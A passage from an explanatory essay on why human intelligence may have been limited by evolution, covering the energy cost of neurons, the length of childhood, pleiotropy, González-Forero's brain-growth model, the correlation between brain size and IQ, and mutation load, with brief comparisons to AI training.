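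In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello herself warns against generalising too quickly. She would like to see the same experiment in other species, especially mammals such as mice, because different animals may support a large brain in different ways. A few generations of breeding also draw only on existing genetic variation. With more time, selection might produce the same brain with fewer drawbacks.

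### Mice bred for a faster metabolism

Researchers at the University of Białystok in Poland bred one line of mice for high resting energy use and another for low, after allowing for body weight, until the two lines differed by 50 per cent. The high-energy mice had larger livers, hearts and kidneys for their size, but their brains were no larger. Even so, they were better at learning which cues led to a reward and which to something unpleasant.

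Goncerzewicz, Bonda-Ostaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*, looked for the reason in the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for forming memories. The hippocampus was the same size in both lines. In the high-energy mice, it contained much more of an enzyme that cells use to release energy, which suggests that their neurons used more fuel. Neurons in the region where most signals enter the hippocampus also had more of the tiny spines that receive signals from other neurons. The high-energy mice had more densely packed neurons than ordinary mice, though not significantly more than the low-energy line.

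If this holds up, extra energy can improve learning without enlarging the brain. The birth canal would then matter even less, since a lineage with plenty of food but a narrow pelvis could still have become more intelligent.

The evidence is thin, however. The experiment had four lines of ordinary mice but only one high-energy and one low-energy line, so chance genetic differences could explain part of the result. Goncerzewicz and colleagues correctly treated each line, rather than each mouse, as a single observation, but this left several of the main differences at or just short of the usual threshold of statistical significance. Hungrier mice may also try harder for a reward, though this would not explain why the high-energy mice were better at recognising unpleasant cues.

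### Are mammal neurons as cheap as neurons can be?

How strictly food limits brain size depends on how much energy each neuron uses. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans. Brain sizes differed enormously, but glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 per cent, so a brain's energy use rises roughly in proportion to its number of neurons. A human brain has about 90 billion neurons and uses 400 kilocalories a day, or about 4.4 kilocalories per billion neurons. If no neuron could run on less energy, a person with twice as many would need another 400 kilocalories a day.

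Studies of birds suggest that neurons can run on less energy than those of mammals do. Birds also pack neurons more tightly, and a macaw's 20-gram brain has as many as a squirrel monkey's 30-gram brain. *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements from pigeons. As Scientific American's *Pigeon Neurons Use Much Less Energy Than Those of Mammals* explains, the team injected ten pigeons with a radioactive substance similar to glucose and used a scanner to measure how much glucose each gram of brain tissue used. They then divided by the number of neurons per gram, which an earlier study had counted in other birds. They found that a pigeon neuron uses about a third as much glucose as the average mammal neuron.

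At that rate of energy use, a brain with as many neurons as ours would need about 7 watts, and 20 watts would support 270 billion neurons. Von Eugen doubts that the smaller size of bird neurons explains the whole difference and suggests that a more efficient layout or a warmer body may contribute.

However, a neuron that uses little energy and has few connections may contribute less to thinking than one that uses more energy and has many. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* finds that each synapse may use five or six times less energy in humans and rhesus monkeys than in rats and cats, even though each neuron uses a similar amount. A fair comparison with pigeons would need to measure what each brain can do with its energy, and nobody has done that.

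Mammal neurons can also change in ways that should save energy. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (Szegedi, Douida and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on neurons that use a lot of energy because they fire very rapidly. In humans, 60 to 80 per cent of these cells have insulation on their outgoing fibres, compared with 25 to 40 per cent in mice. The human cells' membranes also leak less charge, so the cells use less energy pumping it back. However, a less leaky membrane responds more slowly, and human neurons need further adaptations to make up for this. The evidence for the energy savings is indirect, because it comes from the cells' structure and electrical behaviour and not from measurements of their energy use.

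The newest evidence comes from harvester ants. Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, removed the brains of worker ants from 11 related species and measured how much oxygen the brains used over about an hour. Each gram of brain used ten times as much energy in the species with the smallest workers as in the species with the largest. Brains took 38 per cent of resting energy in one small species and 6 per cent in the largest. One species' brain, at 0.229 milligrams, used slightly less energy in total than another's that was half as heavy, at 0.114 milligrams (1.64 microwatts compared with 1.76).

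Brain tissue used the most energy per gram in the ant lineages that branched off early and the least in the more recent ones, which Perl and colleagues take as a sign that selection has favoured lower energy use. But tissue that uses less energy may also do less per gram. Small ants perform the same jobs as large ones with much less brain tissue, so their tissue may have to do more per gram. The study didn't test how well any of the ants learned or solved problems.

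Together, these findings make it unlikely that mammal neurons use as little energy as evolution could achieve. For the argument from evolutionary constraints, this supports the idea that mammals are at a local optimum, with a kind of neuron that birds improved on. But it also makes scarce food a less rigid limit, since selection could respond by reducing the energy each neuron uses as well as by keeping brains small. The gain from more efficient neurons may also be modest. In the simple model in the first section, where each doubling of brain size adds the same benefit, cutting the energy used per neuron to a third raises the benefit by 1.1a, or about a sixth of the original 6.9a. A later section discusses how far brains are from the physical limits on energy use.

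### Childhood as a cost in time

Food and time are connected, because a child who spends most of its energy on its brain has less left for growing. Kuzawa, Leonard and colleagues found that from infancy to puberty, the body grows more slowly when the brain needs more glucose. In Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014), they conclude that humans evolved to grow slowly to free fuel for the brain. Many other things change between infancy and puberty, so the pattern doesn't prove this, but the brain uses enough energy to make it plausible.

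A long childhood is useful because it gives a large brain time to learn. It is also dangerous, because an animal that dies before it breeds leaves no offspring, however much it has learned. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a podcast interview, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the prospects of advanced AI, uses a small mammal or lizard to show how quickly this risk mounts up. Suppose that half of the young die every three months. If they need three months to grow up, one in two survives. If they need thirty months, they must survive ten such periods in a row, and only one in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, does. Ten times as much learning therefore cuts survival 512-fold. (Shulman says 1,024, which is the reduction compared with no childhood at all.)

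| Time spent learning | Share of young that survive | Cost of a training run of the same relative length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| 12 months | 1 in 16 | 4 |
| 30 months | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |

The last column gives Shulman's comparison with AI. Training a system for ten times as long costs roughly ten times as much in computing. If a machine breaks down partway through, engineers can restart from a saved copy, so a long training run has no risk comparable to the death of a young animal.

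The best length of childhood depends on the death rate. If the young die at a constant rate m per month, the chance of surviving T months is e^(−mT). If the benefit of learning is proportional to T, the expected benefit is proportional to T·e^(−mT), which is greatest when T = 1/m. For Shulman's animal, m is about 0.23 and the best childhood lasts a little over four months. An animal with a tenth of that death rate would do best with about 43 months. The risk of early death can therefore limit learning.

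Shulman points out that humans are large, long-lived animals who learn from one another, so a long childhood has smaller drawbacks and larger benefits for us. If 2 per cent of children died each year, to take an invented figure, ten more years of childhood would kill about 18 per cent of them. That is a heavy loss, but far smaller than a 512-fold reduction. The 512-fold example explains why mice have short childhoods much better than it explains why humans don't have longer ones. For people, the years of food and care that each child needs may matter as much as the risk of death.

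Shulman goes further and argues that animals get far too little training for the size of their brains. He relies on the "Chinchilla" rule, which researchers at DeepMind derived from experiments on how to divide computing power between making an AI model larger and training it on more data. He says the rule would call for many millions of years of education for a brain the size of ours. That number shouldn't be taken literally, because the rule describes a particular kind of artificial network, and Shulman himself says that brains learn more efficiently than AI models. Short lives may have favoured quick learners, much as scarce food favoured efficient brains. Longer training can give a machine far more experience than any person could have, but it doesn't by itself make the machine learn more from each piece of that experience.

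## Development and pleiotropy: can intelligence change without changing other traits?

An engineer can fit a computer with a faster processor without changing anything else. Evolution often cannot change one part of an animal alone, because all the parts grow from a single cell and the same genes help build many of them. This effect of one gene on several traits is called pleiotropy. If mutations that improve the brain usually damage something else, human intelligence could have stopped rising even where food was plentiful and births were easy.

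### Why evolution cannot redesign the brain from scratch

An animal has to stay alive while it grows. An embryo's heart starts to beat before it has finished forming, and a newborn's brain has to control breathing years before its wiring is complete. Later steps in development build on earlier ones, so a mutation with a large effect on an early step often kills the embryo. Each generation must also survive and reproduce, so evolution can't go through a series of failed prototypes on the way to a better design, as engineers often do.

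One result is the odd route of a nerve that controls the voice box. In fish, the corresponding nerve runs fairly directly from the brain to the gills, passing behind a blood vessel. When necks evolved and the heart moved into the chest, the vessel moved down and the nerve stretched to follow it. In people, the nerve runs down into the chest and back up to the throat, and in giraffes the detour is several metres long.

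The basic plan of the brain is just as old. All vertebrates have essentially the same series of segments from the forebrain to the spinal cord, and no lineage has added any (Imam, Kielo and colleagues, 2026, *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*). Vertebrate brains have therefore covered only a small range of possible designs, and may be at a local optimum.

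### Do brain regions grow together?

Evolution could also have raised intelligence by enlarging the brain regions that matter most for reasoning, without a new design. Biologists have disagreed since the 1990s about how easily one region can grow without the others.

Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington argued that brain regions mostly grow together. In *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (1995), they analysed data on 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores (small insect-eating mammals) and found that the size of the whole brain predicted the sizes of its parts very well. The brain regions of different mammals form their neurons in much the same order, and the regions that form last become disproportionately large in big brains.

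Suppose, for example, that the cells that produce neurons double in number with each division, and that one region gets its neurons after 10 divisions and another after 20. If evolution stretches the whole schedule by a tenth, the first region gains one division and doubles in size, while the second gains two and quadruples. On this view, selection for almost any ability would tend to enlarge the whole brain except the parts that deal with smell. The neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, would grow most because it forms late. A later paper, *Developmental structure in brain evolution*, suggests that the large human cortex may have begun as a by-product of this process and only later become useful for advanced thinking.

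Newer data show the same pattern. Imam and colleagues compared 182 mammal species, using a core set of brain structures as their measure of overall size. When the core doubles, the hippocampus typically grows 1.8-fold and the neocortex 2.6-fold. The correlation between core and neocortex size is 0.99, but because brain size varies so much across the species, even a correlation this high allows large departures from the trend. An armadillo's neocortex is 2.8 times smaller than the trend predicts, and its hippocampus is twice as large as predicted.

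Robert Barton and Paul Harvey emphasised such departures from the trend. Primates have about five times as much neocortex as insectivores, after allowing for the size of the rest of the brain. Barton and Harvey also found that strongly connected regions tend to change size together, whatever happens to other regions. They concluded that regions evolve together mainly because they work together. For example, a larger visual area is of little use if the regions that send it signals stay small, so selection favours enlarging both.

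The two explanations predict similar brain sizes, so both sides have drawn support from the same measurements. Avin, Currie and Montgomery (2021), in *An agent-based model clarifies the importance of functional and developmental integration*, demonstrated this problem with simulated animals. In some populations, a mutation changed every brain region at once, and in others each region could change separately. When regions depended on one another to be useful, they stayed similar in size even if they could change separately. The populations also competed. When brain tissue brought moderate benefits relative to its drawbacks, populations whose regions could change separately tended to win if the regions worked independently, and populations whose regions changed together tended to win if the regions depended on one another. Selection may therefore have favoured linked growth, and could undo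 it.

Genetic studies can test this more directly, because if brain regions must grow together, the same genes should control their sizes. In *Brain evolution and development*, Montgomery, Mundy and Barton review studies that mapped these genes within species, and conclude that the genes for different regions overlap too little to prevent the regions from changing separately. They also list genes that changed during human evolution and affect only part of the brain. One of them, a duplicated gene called ARHGAP11B, makes the cells that produce cortical neurons renew themselves for longer. Other genes, such as ASPM, seem to affect the whole brain.

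Brain and body size can also change separately. In *The domesticated brain*, Henriksen, Johnsson and colleagues (2016) crossed domestic chickens with their wild ancestors and found that separate sets of genes controlled brain mass and body mass. Domestication had greatly enlarged the body but enlarged the brain much less, and most of the brain's growth was in the cerebellum. Guppies bred for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, did better in several cognitive tests. According to *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*, researchers have reported no reduction in gut size or number of offspring in these fish, unlike in guppies bred for a larger brain overall.

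Barton is a party to the dispute, and the genetic evidence is incomplete. Avin and colleagues note that many of the differences among living members of a species may come from slightly harmful mutations that will not last, and that the mutations behind lasting evolutionary change may affect more brain regions at once. *Convergent mosaic brain evolution* reports that most studies of the major regions still find that they scale together. Linked growth is probably common in mammals, but regions can also change separately.

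Even complete linkage between the sizes of brain regions might not have mattered much for human intelligence. The neocortex and the white matter beneath it make up about four-fifths of the human brain. Doubling them alone would make the brain 1.8 times as large, while doubling everything would make it twice as large, so linkage would add only a quarter to the extra tissue. Reasoning seems to involve areas spread across much of the cortex, so this estimate is probably closer to the truth than one based on a small region. If reasoning depended on a region that made up 1 per cent of the brain, linkage would multiply the extra tissue a hundredfold.

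### González-Forero's model of human brain growth

The size of the whole brain may still depend on what happens elsewhere in the body. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), Mauricio González-Forero mathematically modelled how the hominin brain tripled in size over the past four million years. He concluded that selection for something other than brain size could have caused the expansion, because brain growth was developmentally linked to fertility.

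The model follows females from birth to age 47 in steps of a tenth of a year. Each has three kinds of tissue: brain, mature ovarian follicles (structures about to release eggs) and everything else. Her body size and her skill at getting food determine how much energy she has. She uses part of it to maintain her tissues and the rest to grow. Genes control how she divides the growth energy among the three tissues at each of the 470 ages, which gives 1,410 inherited quantities that can mutate.

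The figures for how much energy brain and body tissue use come from measurements. Half of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills. A large brain therefore uses up energy in childhood and makes up for it only if those skills later bring in enough food. Females may have to find food alone or with a partner, or compete for it one against one or in pairs.

Survival in the model does not depend on any trait, and the number of offspring is proportional to the mass of follicles. Brain size therefore has no direct effect on fitness and can evolve only through its association with follicles:

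change in brain size at age a = ι · Σⱼ L(a, j) · s(j)

Here s(j) is the strength of selection for more follicles at age j, and ι (iota) reflects how quickly new mutations arise. L(a, j) is positive if mutations that enlarge the brain at age a also tend to increase the follicles at age j, and negative if they tend to reduce them. The sum runs over all ages j. In the simulations, larger brains were associated with fewer follicles early in life but more later, and the later gain outweighed the earlier loss.

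González-Forero first let the population evolve to australopithecine size, then made females get much more of their food alone and let learning keep bringing benefits for longer, as it might in a culture that accumulates knowledge. The females' brains evolved from about 0.6 kilograms to 1.3, close to the average for women today, and their bodies from about 30 kilograms to 50. They became fertile later in life but were more fertile as adults. Cooperation, by contrast, favoured smaller brains, because females could rely on their partners' skills.

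Changing only how females get food and how much learning helps lets the model reproduce the adult brain and body sizes of seven species. This is less impressive than it sounds because three of the model's 26 parameters were set to the values that best reproduced those sizes, as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) explain in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* They took 12 other parameters from measurements and chose some parameters by hand to make growth look realistic.

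The model's predictions about how brains grew and evolved are a better test, and the results are mixed. It predicts that *Homo habilis*, an early small-brained species, reached its adult brain size at two or three years of age, *Homo erectus* at seven or eight, and modern humans after twelve. This order is plausible, and brain scans suggest that modern human brain volume peaks at about twelve. But the model predicts spurts of brain growth that do not appear in averaged human data. In the model, Neanderthal brains also reach their final size too early in evolution, and the *Homo habilis* brain fluctuates between about 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it stabilizes.

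The most serious objection concerns how to interpret the central result, that selection acts directly only on follicles. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles accept that this follows necessarily from their assumptions about survival and fertility. They call brain size a by-product, but brains in the model help females find food, which lets them grow more follicles. When indirect effects are included, selection usually favours larger brains at the start of the expansion and slightly smaller ones by the end. One could equally say that brains grew because cleverer females found more to eat. According to the 2025 paper, a later version of the model could include a direct benefit for survival, but the expansion does not need one.

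Grabowski (2016), in *Bigger Brains Led to Bigger Bodies?*, had reached almost the opposite conclusion, that selection for larger brains also enlarged our ancestors' bodies, because some genes affect both. González-Forero replies that such an analysis depends on assuming that genetic links stay constant and that selection on other traits doesn't matter. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* also attributes more than 55 million years of growth in primates' brain size relative to body size to natural selection.

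The fossil evidence is inconclusive. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, tested six models of evolution on 87 skulls. For the main change in braincase shape in our lineage, random drift received 96 per cent of the statistical support and steady selection in one direction only 4 per cent. But they had to group the skulls into six stages for this lineage, and a trend is easy to miss in such a short series. For braincase size, the best model was fluctuation around an average, even though braincases had grown considerably between the first stage and the third.

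Independent evidence for a link between brains and fertility is still weak. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite a large overlap between the genes active in the brain and in the testis, but a gene can be active in two organs without enlarging both. *The Placental Steroid Hypothesis of Human Brain Evolution* (Tsompanidis, Burton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different link with reproduction, through sex hormones that the placenta produces.

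The model supports the premise that evolutionary constraints limited the brain. In the model, brain size depends on how an animal gets its food and how much it gains from learning, and evolution stops when development no longer supplies mutations that would increase fertility. Nothing in the model suggests that a 1.3-kilogram brain is close to the best possible for reasoning.

### Fisher's geometric model

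Pleiotropy could also have limited intelligence by making helpful mutations rare. The geneticist R. A. Fisher explained how in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). In his model, an animal is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its n traits. The animal is a distance d from the point with the best combination of traits. A mutation moves the animal a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if the animal ends up closer to the best point.

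If θ is the angle between the direction of the mutation and the direction of the best point, the square of the new distance is d² + r² − 2dr·cos θ. This is smaller than d² only if cos θ is greater than r/2d. When there are many dimensions, most directions are almost at right angles to any given direction. The value of cos θ then roughly follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the chance that a mutation helps is approximately

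1 − Φ(r√n/2d)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, is less than z.

| Number of traits (n) | Chance of helping if r/2d = 0.1 | Chance of helping if r/2d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 100 | 16 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 1,000 | under 0.1 per cent | 38 per cent |

A mutation with r/2d = 0.1 moves the animal by a fifth of its distance from the best point. Such a mutation almost never helps an animal with 1,000 traits, because it is nearly certain to disturb too many traits that were already about right. Mutations a tenth as large still help fairly often, but their benefits are so small that they usually disappear by chance before they can spread. More complex animals should therefore adapt more slowly.

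This calculation assumes that every mutation affects every trait. In *Genomic patterns of pleiotropy and the evolution of complexity* (2010), Wang, Liao and Zhang tested that assumption in yeast, nematode worms and mice, and found that a typical gene affected less than a tenth of the traits measured. The mapping studies of brain regions are also evidence against the assumption. If a mutation affects only ten traits, and the animal's other traits are already close to their best values, then the relevant n is 10 and the chance that the mutation helps rises from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent. The chance rises much less if all 1,000 traits are equally far from their best values, because the ten that change then account for only a small part of the distance d.

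Large human studies give more reason to think that changing intelligence would also change other traits. In *A global overview of pleiotropy and genetic architecture in complex traits*, Watanabe and colleagues (2019) combined results for 558 traits and found that 90 per cent of the stretches of DNA associated with one trait overlapped with stretches associated with others. But a stretch of DNA can contain several variants with separate effects, so this figure overstates how often a single mutation changes many traits.

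Pleiotropy probably slowed the evolution of intelligence but is unlikely to have stopped it. The human brain tripled in size in a few million years, while thousands of other traits had to keep working.

### Links with psychiatric and neurological conditions

The genes that make people more intelligent may also make them more vulnerable to illness. Researchers test this by estimating genetic correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and measure how far the same inherited differences affect two traits.

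In *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals identifies new genetic and functional links to intelligence* (2018), Savage, Jansen and colleagues analysed people's DNA and intelligence test scores. Genetic variants linked to higher scores tended to be linked to a lower risk of schizophrenia, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and Alzheimer's disease. If there were a general trade-off between intelligence and mental health, those variants should have been linked to a higher risk.

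Autism is the main exception, with a genetic correlation of roughly 0.2. This is small, since it means that the genetic influences on one trait account for only 0.2², or 4 per cent, of the genetic variation in the other. The correlation also reflects common variants, each with a tiny effect. Rare mutations that greatly raise the chance of autism often reduce cognitive ability. A later section discusses how much harm such mutations do in general.

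Even a strong correlation would not prove a trade-off. Two variants that lie close together on a chromosome may affect different traits but be inherited together. Clever people may be more likely to get a diagnosis or to volunteer for research. If people who score highly on intelligence tests tend to have children with partners who carry variants linked to autism, variants for the two traits will occur together in their children even if no variant affects both. To show a trade-off, researchers would need to find that the same change that improves thinking also causes the harm, and that evolution could not have produced the benefit without the harm.

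Starr and Fraser (2025) describe a possible case in *A General Principle of Neuronal Evolution Reveals a Human-Accelerated Neuron Type Potentially Underlying the High Prevalence of Autism in Humans*. They compared gene activity in more than a million neurons from six mammal species. Common neuron types had generally changed less during evolution than rare ones, presumably because a change to a common type affects more of the brain. But the most common type in the neocortex, which carries signals between parts of it, had changed unusually fast in humans compared with other apes. Genes associated with autism had become much less active in these cells, and the pattern of changes suggested that natural selection was responsible. Starr and Fraser propose that the lower activity benefited our ancestors in some way but left these neurons with less protection against further disruption.

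If they are right, this is a true trade-off, because a single change brought both the benefit and the vulnerability. But nobody knows what the benefit was, or whether it involved intelligence. The study measured gene activity, not ability, and we have no good way to find out how common autism is in chimpanzees. A trade-off of this kind can also be temporary, since later mutations may restore the lost protection while keeping the benefit.

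### Counterparts in trained networks

Artificial neural networks learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between their units. Each connection usually affects how the network handles many different inputs, so, as with pleiotropy, improving one ability can harm others. Networks trained on a new task often get worse at older ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Engineers can reduce it by mixing examples of the old tasks into the new training, but abilities that nobody tests may still decline.

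Fisher's calculation assumes that mutations are random, so it does not apply to the usual method of training neural networks. That method calculates which way to adjust every connection at once to reduce the network's errors on a batch of examples. A small enough step in that direction will reduce those errors, whether the network has a thousand connections or a trillion. Too large a step can make the errors worse, and the network can still get stuck at a local optimum, but its size does not make improvements rare.

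Some trade-offs between brain regions come from the tasks themselves, so they apply to machines as well. Imam and colleagues found that no single wiring pattern was best for all the networks they examined, which were trained on images, speech, touch, smells and relational memory (remembering how things are connected). In the networks for sight, hearing and touch, each unit drew mainly on neighbouring parts of the input. In those for smell and memory, units drew on scattered parts, and performance fell sharply when the researchers restricted the units to local connections.

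Engineers can avoid linked growth much more easily than evolution can. In a second experiment, Imam and colleagues simulated the evolution of a combined network with a fixed number of units. A movable boundary separated the networks for smell and memory from the other three, and the networks on each side shared that side's units equally. When they selected for a better sense of smell, the memory network inevitably grew too, although its performance did not count towards selection. An engineer could enlarge the smell network alone, or add units to all five, which would require more computing.

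A network also doesn't need to be useful while it is still learning, and its developers can abandon a failed design and lose only time and money. But new AI systems reuse chips, software and training methods that engineers refined for earlier ones, so a very different design may perform worse at first and attract little investment, even if it would eventually do better.

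## Differences among people: how much would a larger or healthier brain add?

Difficult births, scarce food and linked development may all have kept human brains small, but these limits don't show how much cleverer a person with a larger brain would be. Comparing people gives some numbers, because brain size and test scores both vary. About two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. One standard deviation is roughly 10 per cent for brain size and, by convention, 15 points for IQ.

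### Brain size and test scores

The first study to compare MRI brain scans with intelligence test scores, in 1991, covered 40 college students and found a correlation of 0.51. Estimates have fallen as samples have grown. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples totalling more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. At that correlation, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score an average of 0.24 standard deviations, or 3.6 IQ points, above the mean. Brain size accounts for 0.24², or about 6 per cent, of the variation in scores. Pietschnig and colleagues also redid the calculation with many other reasonable choices of studies and methods. The estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26.

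Researchers are more likely to publish strong results. In an earlier meta-analysis, the average correlation between brain size and intelligence was 0.30 in published reports but only 0.17 in unpublished ones. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, avoided this problem by registering their plan in advance. They analysed scans of 13,608 adults in the UK Biobank, allowed for sex, age, height and ancestry, and found a correlation of 0.19. This is probably too low, because the test had only 13 questions and lasted two minutes, and people's scores varied a good deal from one occasion to another. Correcting for this raises the estimate to about 0.25. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 from another analysis of 18,426 people in the same database. The true correlation is probably between 0.2 and 0.3.

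Another factor, such as good food in childhood, could cause both large brains and high scores. Comparing siblings removes many such influences, because siblings usually grow up in the same home. It also removes the effect of people's choice of partners, which, as with autism, could link the two traits even if neither affected the other. Chance decides which of a parent's genes each child inherits, so if partner choice were the only link, a sibling with the genes for a larger head would be no more likely to have those for a higher score.

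*Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families* (Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues) compared 36 pairs of siblings and found a correlation close to zero, but with so few pairs the standard error is about 0.17. A larger study, *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019), later found a correlation of 0.18 within families, which the earlier study could easily have missed.

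Genetic evidence also suggests that the link is partly causal. As Lee and Morris (2025) explain, if larger brains make people more intelligent, gene variants that enlarge the brain should also raise test scores. In one study, all 24 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume did so. The chance of this would be about 1 in 17 million if each variant were equally likely to raise or lower scores. Variants that raise scores need not enlarge the brain, because a gene can affect intelligence without changing brain size. Of 243 variants linked to test scores, only 62 per cent affected brain volume in the same direction. Studies with more variants have since found a weaker pattern, and Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a stand-in for the real cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions.

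### What doubling the brain would add

In his interview with Patel, Carl Shulman uses these figures to estimate how much doubling brain size would add to ability. He treats a doubling as eight standard deviations of brain size and multiplies by a correlation of 0.25, which gives two standard deviations of ability. A doubling is 7.3 standard deviations (ln 2 / ln 1.1) if each makes the brain 10 per cent larger than the one before, or 10 if each adds a tenth of the original volume.

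| Correlation | Gain if counted in proportion (7.3 steps) | Gain if counted by volume (10 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (siblings) | 1.3 standard deviations | 1.8 standard deviations |
| 0.24 (meta-analysis) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.30 (Shulman's upper figure) | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The UK Biobank results are similar. Nave and colleagues found that an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher. At that rate, another 1,340 cubic centimetres, the volume of a whole adult brain, would add 1.9 standard deviations.

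If the correlation between brain size and intelligence is 0.24 to 0.30, doubling brain size would add 1.7 to 3 standard deviations, or about 26 to 45 IQ points. About one person in 20 scores at least 1.7 standard deviations above average, and one in 740 scores at least 3 above, so an average person with a doubled brain would still fall within the range of people alive today. A wider birth canal might have allowed smaller increases. At a correlation of 0.24, a brain 20 per cent larger would add about half a standard deviation, and one 70 per cent larger would add 1.3 to 1.7. Since a doubled brain would also need another 20 watts, Shulman concludes that the advantages and disadvantages of more intelligence were fairly closely balanced.

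All these predictions extend a line far beyond the data, since only about one person in 44 has a brain more than 20 per cent larger than average. Counting in proportion assumes that each doubling of brain size adds the same benefit, as in the simple model in the first section, while counting by volume assumes that each extra cubic centimetre adds the same benefit. For a 20 per cent increase, the two methods give 1.9 and 2 steps, so we cannot tell from existing brains which is right. For a brain ten times as large, counting in proportion gives 24 steps and predicts a gain of 5.8 standard deviations, while counting by volume gives 90 steps and predicts a gain of 21.6.

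Even the lower predictions may be too high. Nave and colleagues found that the link between size and scores seemed to weaken or disappear among people with the smallest and largest brains. In their sample, men's brains were about 1.2 standard deviations larger than women's. At a correlation of 0.24, this should put men's average score about 0.3 standard deviations above women's, but the differences were very small, so other features of the brain can evidently make up for smaller size.

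The predictions could also be far too low. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. The same calculation predicts that a person with a brain that small would score 1.6 to 2.8 standard deviations below average. Many people with such scores can hold a conversation and do a job, which no chimpanzee can. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in more than size, so size alone may not explain the gap. But evolution had millions of years to adapt the brain's wiring and the length of childhood to a larger brain. Someone who has a large brain today has a body and childhood suited to an average one. And if volume is only a rough guide to the number of neurons, the correlation with volume understates the effect of adding neurons.

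### Mutation load

Every child has mutations that neither parent carried. Most of those that have any effect are harmful, and selection removes them slowly, so everyone carries some. The harm they do is called the mutation load. Suppose mutation damages a gene at a rate u per generation, and a damaged copy reduces its carrier's number of children by a fraction s. Damaged copies accumulate until selection removes them as fast as mutation produces them, which happens when their frequency is about u/s. If u is 1 in 100,000, about one copy in 1,000 is damaged when s is 1 per cent, and about one in 100 when s is 0.1 per cent.

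Mutations that slightly lower intelligence can therefore become fairly common if they hardly affect how many children people have. In Shulman's example, if resistance to malaria affects survival more than being a slightly cleverer hunter does, selection will first remove the mutations that weaken resistance. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* summarises an argument by Penke and colleagues that intelligence is also easy to damage because so many genes affect it.

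Researchers can now look for this damage directly in large genetic databases. In *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) examined the protein-coding DNA of about 455,000 people in the UK Biobank. People with a larger number of rare variants that cut a protein short had less schooling, slower reactions and lower reasoning scores. They identified eight genes in which such variants had large effects. People with one damaged copy of a gene called KDM5B scored 0.55 standard deviations lower on reasoning, or about 8 IQ points. Mice with one damaged copy did worse than normal mice in memory tests, and mice with two did worse still, which is good evidence that the damage itself impairs cognition.

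van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, raised the number of genes to 26, though they had to estimate scores for the 38 per cent of participants who had never taken the test. Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, found lower scores among carriers of damaging variants in a sample that excluded people with schizophrenia, so that illness does not explain the link.

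Upbringing doesn't seem to explain it either. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) compared 958 children with their parents. The children's damaging variants predicted their scores about as well after the researchers accounted for their parents' variants. In the full sample of 6,495 children, the effect weakened between the ages of 4 and 16, so some children may partly catch up.

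These variants look like uncorrected errors rather than trade-offs. Six of the eight genes that Chen and colleagues identified are pleiotropic, meaning they also affect other traits. KDM5B, for example, also affects muscle strength and bone density. The mutant mice had skeletal abnormalities as well as poorer memories, so repairing such a gene would probably help both the brain and the skeleton.

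It is harder to say how much a person would gain without any such errors. Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate that rare variants in protein-coding DNA explain 1 per cent of the variation in adult cognitive performance. The average loss can be substantial even when the variants explain so little of the variation. Suppose that each variant lowers a person's score by e standard deviations and that people carry k of them on average, with the number varying by chance. The variance due to the variants is then k·e², and the average loss is k·e. If k·e² is 0.01, the average loss is 0.01/e standard deviations.

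| Loss from each variant (standard deviations) | Variants per person | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

Many tiny errors could thus lower the average person's IQ by 15 points and still explain very little of the differences between people. Chen and colleagues found that people with a protein-shortening variant in one of the more sensitive genes had about 0.1 standard deviations less schooling on average, which favours the middle row. However, the estimate of 1 per cent leaves out rare variants in the rest of the genome, so the full load could be larger.

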